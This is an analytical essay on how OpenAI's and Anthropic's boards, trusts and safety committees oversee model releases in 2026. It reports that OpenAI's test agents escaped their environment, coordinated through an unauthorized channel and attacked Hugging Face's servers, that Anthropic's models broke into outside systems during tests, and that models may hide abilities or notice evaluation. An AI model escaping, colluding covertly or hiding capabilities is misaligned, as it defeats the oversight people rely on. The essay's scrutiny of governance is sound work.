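Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. She said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026). This did not surprise her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

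Toner had made more serious complaints in a 2024 podcast. She said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and had not told them he owned the company's start-up investment fund. At the trial, Altman said he had held the fund only temporarily and had never received money from it.

Directors who joined the board later defended the ChatGPT launch by saying that it used a model customers had already had for months. That is a reasonable defense of the launch, but it doesn't address the safety processes. A board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety checks has no good way to judge whether any model is safe, so the review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it seems.

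Toner has an interest in defending her vote, but Lopatto found her account similar to that of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) also reports that former board members criticised Altman's honesty. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the verdict was on Musk's claims, not on how well Altman had kept his directors informed.

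### The Foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all the company's directors.

The other shareholders have some power too. With a two-thirds vote they can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who had fought the original plan. Suppose that this means two-thirds of all votes, that each share has one vote, and that the Foundation votes its whole stake against a removal. The share of the other votes needed is then

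0.667 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 90%.

Even if the other shareholders managed that, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Directors judging whether a model is safe must therefore put the public first, whereas directors of an ordinary company may weigh harm to outsiders but have no duty to.

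OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after Altman dismantled a safety team. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman led the committee himself and that it could only make recommendations. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could now delay a release.

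The 2025 agreements made the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the Foundation's board and allow it to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is valuable because, if the committee worried that the tests had missed something, it would not have to prove that the model had exceeded a threshold.

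The exact limits of the committee's power are unclear. Not For Private Gain says the agreements partly define the committee's powers by reference to earlier practice. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published apparently describes that practice. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that the company's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. They belong to a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's plans, but they are right that the articles don't define the term. The attorneys general did specify that safety and security issues include everything the committee decides. That protects a decision once the committee has made it, but does not settle which matters managers have to bring to the committee.

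### From a test result to the committee

OpenAI calls its safety framework for the most dangerous capabilities the Preparedness Framework. Under it, a decision to release a model goes through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
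3. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it.

The framework does not require a committee vote before a release. In practice the committee seems to look at models before they come out, since Kolter has referred to its "final review". This is still more board involvement than in the frameworks at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which leave the decision to executives and staff.

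The committee's weakness is that it reviews risks last, after the advisory group and the chief executive. If the advisory group underrates a danger and the chief executive accepts its view, the committee may receive a summary that gives it no reason to ask questions. In the earlier example, an engineer's warning about an electricity grid was lost in much the same way.

The written rules are also out of date. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that the framework still did not reflect the Foundation's separate board or the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

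In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain objects that it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. If it can't do so for the older one, OpenAI could skip the first stage above without risking a fine under SB 53, though the conditions on the committee would still bind OpenAI.

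### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he added that the committee's requests for information or data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's sworn testimony about delays is unusually direct evidence that a developer's board changed a decision because of risk, which is the fifth and hardest test for registering a risk. The testimony benefited OpenAI's side because it helped to show that the nonprofit still had real control, but hundreds of employees could easily have recognised a false claim about delays.

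The missing details matter because a three-day delay to finish paperwork and a three-month delay over biological weapons would both count as formal requests. The committee had been able to delay releases since September 2024, so both delays could also have come before the attorneys general imposed their conditions.

The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays they can easily accept. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what would happen if the committee ordered Altman to hold back the company's most important model for six months. Staff and investors would lose money from a long halt, and their pressure brought Altman back in 2023. But the committee would have a narrower demand to defend than the old board did, and could cite a test result to explain it.

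On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

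This cannot be one of Kolter's two delays, because it came four months after he testified. OpenAI's announcement credited its researchers, and no public evidence shows whether the committee took part. If staff stopped the model before the committee had to, that would be a good sign, because acting early on a warning is safer than relying on the last check.

### A danger before any release

OpenAI's most serious known incident happened during testing, before anyone had to decide on a release. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

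Not For Private Gain draws on OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports to show how many chances there were to stop it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Staff notice agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but do not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
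| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a partial fix |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its models were responsible |

The advocates call the attack foreseeable. That is easier to say in hindsight, as it was with Boeing, and in May the messages may have seemed merely odd. The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then staff had connected the activity to a particular test.

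There is no public record of what the directors knew at any of these points. The committee's duties cover how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee could have demanded stricter testing if someone had told it about the problem. Afterwards, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to halt releases does little to stop an agent that is already attacking another company, so the committee also needs a rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents like those of May and June to it within days.

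### Directors with two jobs

The Foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These nine must put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, but must also consider returns when they vote on most of the company's business. The attorneys general require them to attend yearly training on these duties. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who head large customers and joined both boards in July.

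Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she said that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The Foundation has its own financial reason to dislike delays. Its stake was worth around $190 billion in 2026. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would therefore cost it

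0.01 × $190 billion = $1.9 billion,

compared with the $1 billion or more that it planned to spend in a year. It will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A conscientious director could see a delay as money taken from medical research, without thinking about shareholders at all.

The committee also has little help. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but the teams he listed belong to the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". The committee's part-time directors therefore seem to depend on the company's staff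 for most of what they know about its models.

One of the conditions requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, which should eventually make the committee easier to judge. The first report is due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one by September. The conditions do not require the report to cover the committee's decisions, so Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee had delayed a model and what the committee had heard before the Hugging Face attack.

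The attorneys general can find out more than the public can. Senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Aguilar and Bracy report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, without giving its subject.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who wants AI development to pause, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

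Christiano's appointment appears to meet the condition that a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board by late October. It also gives the committee a member who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works, which few boards have. Christiano has kept his government role but will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

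Christiano has warned that people could soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not doing enough to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). OpenAI has given a formal say over its releases to someone who thinks its current course is too dangerous, which is better evidence that it is open to challenge than any general statement about responsible development.

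Christiano is only one member of the committee. It had four members in late 2025, three of whom also sat on the company's board. If those four have stayed, company directors hold three of the five seats. OpenAI announced the Astra delay less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment became public, but the timing does not show whether he had a part in it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

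By 2 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

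OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

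Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to guard its techniques, even from a trusted evaluator, and a researcher can break a rule while trying to do the job well. Outsiders cannot tell whether there was a clear rule without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned that if people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, employees would have to guess where the line was. People who are guessing will tend to share less. METR's work is one of directors' few sources of information that does not come from managers, so directors have a direct interest in how freely staff can talk to METR.

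Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had earlier said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with board members, according to *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz. SB 53's anonymous staff reports should now make it safer for employees to warn the board, but the law does not settle what they may tell an outside evaluator.

The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. Neither the committee nor either board is known to have replied or looked into the dismissals, though they could have done so privately. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed, so they evidently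 did not think the committee was enough.

The committee has strong grounds to look into the matter, since OpenAI had assigned it to oversee the investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on. It could read the file on the dismissals and then tell the remaining staff exactly what they may share with METR.

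## Anthropic's board, its trust and its risk reports

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release. Anthropic's published rules leave that decision to the chief executive and one other manager, and require a board vote in only one unusual case. Anthropic's directors could still dismiss the chief executive. Most of those directors are chosen by a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company.

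### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Stokel-Walker, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the directors, and the founders control the election of the other three. Sharma reports that one of the four seats the trust fills has extra approval requirements. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

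Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale in the offering, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic set out their voting rights in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Almost none |
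| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, however little of the company they own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

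The trust has a majority of the seats, but when one is empty, its directors may not have a majority of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant after a resignation in May. The other three directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the board's chair; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

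If those two groups had disagreed, the board would have tied three to three and Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the casting vote. The trust could then have lost only because it had not filled a seat.

### Changing the trust or enforcing its terms

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could originally change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

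The new share classes seem to have moved much of that power to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is probably one purpose of the employees' Class E shares. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Outside investors who wanted faster releases would therefore struggle to remove the trust on their own, but the managers it is meant to restrain might succeed with employees' support.

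Enforcing the trust's terms is also hard for outsiders. Sharma reports that to sue, shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake throughout the case. If the voting shares in that calculation were worth $1 trillion, 10% would cost $100 billion, more than the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its whole offering. Anyone who first bought shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027 to sue. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can enforce the terms separately, so in practice enforcement depends mostly on the people the terms bind.

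### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models, according to Sharma's account of the prospectus. Before each release, a staff group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model.

Helping to oversee is a much weaker role than the one OpenAI's committee has. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to leave release decisions to Anthropic's board.

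The committee's influence probably depends on when it sees the test results. Directors who object before the chief executive decides can take the matter to the full board, where the trust's appointees should have a majority. If they learn of the results only after he decides, they have to ask him to reverse the decision, perhaps after customers have started using the model. The committee is the obvious body to do the work Anthropic accepted in the White House Accord, and that role would at least bring it reports from auditors.

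### From a test result to the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework for catastrophic risks, by which it means harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Under the version in force since 8 July, a finding goes through four stages:

1. Specialists assess the models and safeguards and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.
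2. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They promptly send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback.

Directors see what the report's critics inside the company said, which few boards do. But they see it after the two managers have decided.

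The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A developer might admit that AI poses a high risk overall but argue that its own model adds little, because a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's model. If that argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Requiring a vote here is sensible because every developer can make the same argument by pointing to its rivals.

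The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role in a decision. The two managers who would otherwise decide alone probably make that judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy as requiring the directors' approval when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk, which would cover many more cases. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low in absolute terms, so it had little need to argue from marginal risk and probably did not need the directors' approval.

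When the board votes, it votes on a periodic report, and most releases happen between reports. The information in a report can be up to 30 days old at publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model released just after a report's cut-off date could therefore wait about seven months to appear in one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not require directors to approve the analysis.

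The board and the trust have other sources of information. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The board gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach involving a material safety risk. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, so many people could object if it misled the directors.

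### How the promise to stop changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for their safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of this commitment, reports that employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains that the image comes from Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

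The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A later version allowed temporary measures if the required safeguards were not ready, provided the measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped promising to keep its models' risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to delay only in particular circumstances, and only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that are probably helping to double the pace of AI progress.

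| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless, or nobody can tell | No promise to delay |

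The third situation follows from the other two and looks the most likely. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a developer should not keep a promise that makes the world less safe. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment before anything forced it to. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best.

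Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. The rewrite of the policy is therefore one of the few decisions about catastrophic risk that can be traced to Anthropic's directors, and it loosened the company's obligations. A breach of the new policy might not violate California's SB 53, because Anthropic addresses that law in separate documents.

### What the August report told the board

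Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's implications for cybersecurity, identifies the main changes since February. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

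Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed other lapses, and a director who read all 186 pages would have learned a great deal that reflected badly on management. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several of these lapses, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. The company's report also acknowledged that models might have more hidden abilities, or notice more often that they were being tested, than Anthropic believed.

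METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

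The review was "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto it. But Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which also goes to the board under the policy, so directors had access to much the same evidence two months earlier. But none of the three directors the trust had chosen by October had made a career in AI safety. Without an expert to help them, the directors could easily have accepted the rating.

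METR's explanation matters more to a board than the rating does. If the risk is low because the models are not very capable, it may no longer be low once the company trains a stronger one. A board told only that the risk was "low" might have approved the next training run even though the report gave little reason to think that run would be safe.

A test that rarely detects danger also provides little comfort when it finds none. Suppose that directors began with a 20% chance that the risk was high, and that the report would rate it low 95% of the time when it was low and 60% of the time when it was high. After a rating of "low", the chance that the risk was really high would be

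(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a careful 186-page report could leave directors only slightly better informed about the most important question.

The board could not have learned everything from the report. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August, along with a fourth incident from January, because METR, an outside organisation, had asked for records. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

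METR also questioned Anthropic's judgement of whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

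A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the policy's threshold for such research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI doubled the pace of progress while other sources of progress slowed by half, because the overall pace would stay the same. It argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but a board that relied on it could get no warning while AI took over much of the research.

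METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it judged that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By August the directors had good reason to ask for an outside opinion before relying on the second report.

### Two decisions that cost something

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first, and gave up sales to everyone else. In November it released Mythos 5.2 on similar terms and made Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, available to anyone.

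The trustees reportedly took part in the decision on Mythos Preview. Their formal powers at the time were to choose directors, receive Risk Reports, and approve a report if it relied heavily on marginal risk. Unless that condition was met, they could only advise on the release, and management made the decision.

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

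This looks like a management decision too. Amodei announced it, and the policy gives him and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say over development. The directors may well have discussed it, but no vote by the board or the trust is public. Neither of the policy's commitments to delay seems to have applied, so the decision is better evidence that Amodei was willing to wait than that the policy could have forced him to.

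The delay went further than some observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out most unilateral slowing by Anthropic. The delay may still have little effect. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because research continues while a large training run waits. The main benefit would have to come from what Anthropic fixes during the six weeks.

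### If the trust and the founders disagreed

Critics say the structure relies heavily on the people it is supposed to check. Founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

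Commercial pressure will also grow. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), so Anthropic could lose money as well as customers during a long delay. Sharma asks how the board, the trust and management would settle a dispute under such pressure.

One argument for the structure is that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's Foundation would lose billions of dollars if a delay reduced OpenAI's value. The trustees can also replace four directors without asking investors, and those four could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a serious warning. A paper that Fortune covered in June argued that Anthropic's arrangement was better than OpenAI's but had not solved the underlying conflict.

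That power has never been publicly tested. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos and its pretraining delay are evidence of caution, but both decisions appear to have come from managers who already wanted to be careful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with making sacrifices for its principles and having a relatively strong safety culture, but he still considers that culture inadequate. Neither the culture nor those decisions show what would happen if Amodei wanted to release a model and the trust's directors did not.

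The structure is probably better suited to replacing a reckless chief executive than to stopping a single dangerous release. Dismissal is slow and drastic, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff might resist it. The directors could give themselves a milder option by changing the policy to require that the safety and risk committee receive each report, with an outside review, before the chief executive approves it. Anthropic already hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board sees a report, but the policy does not yet require this.
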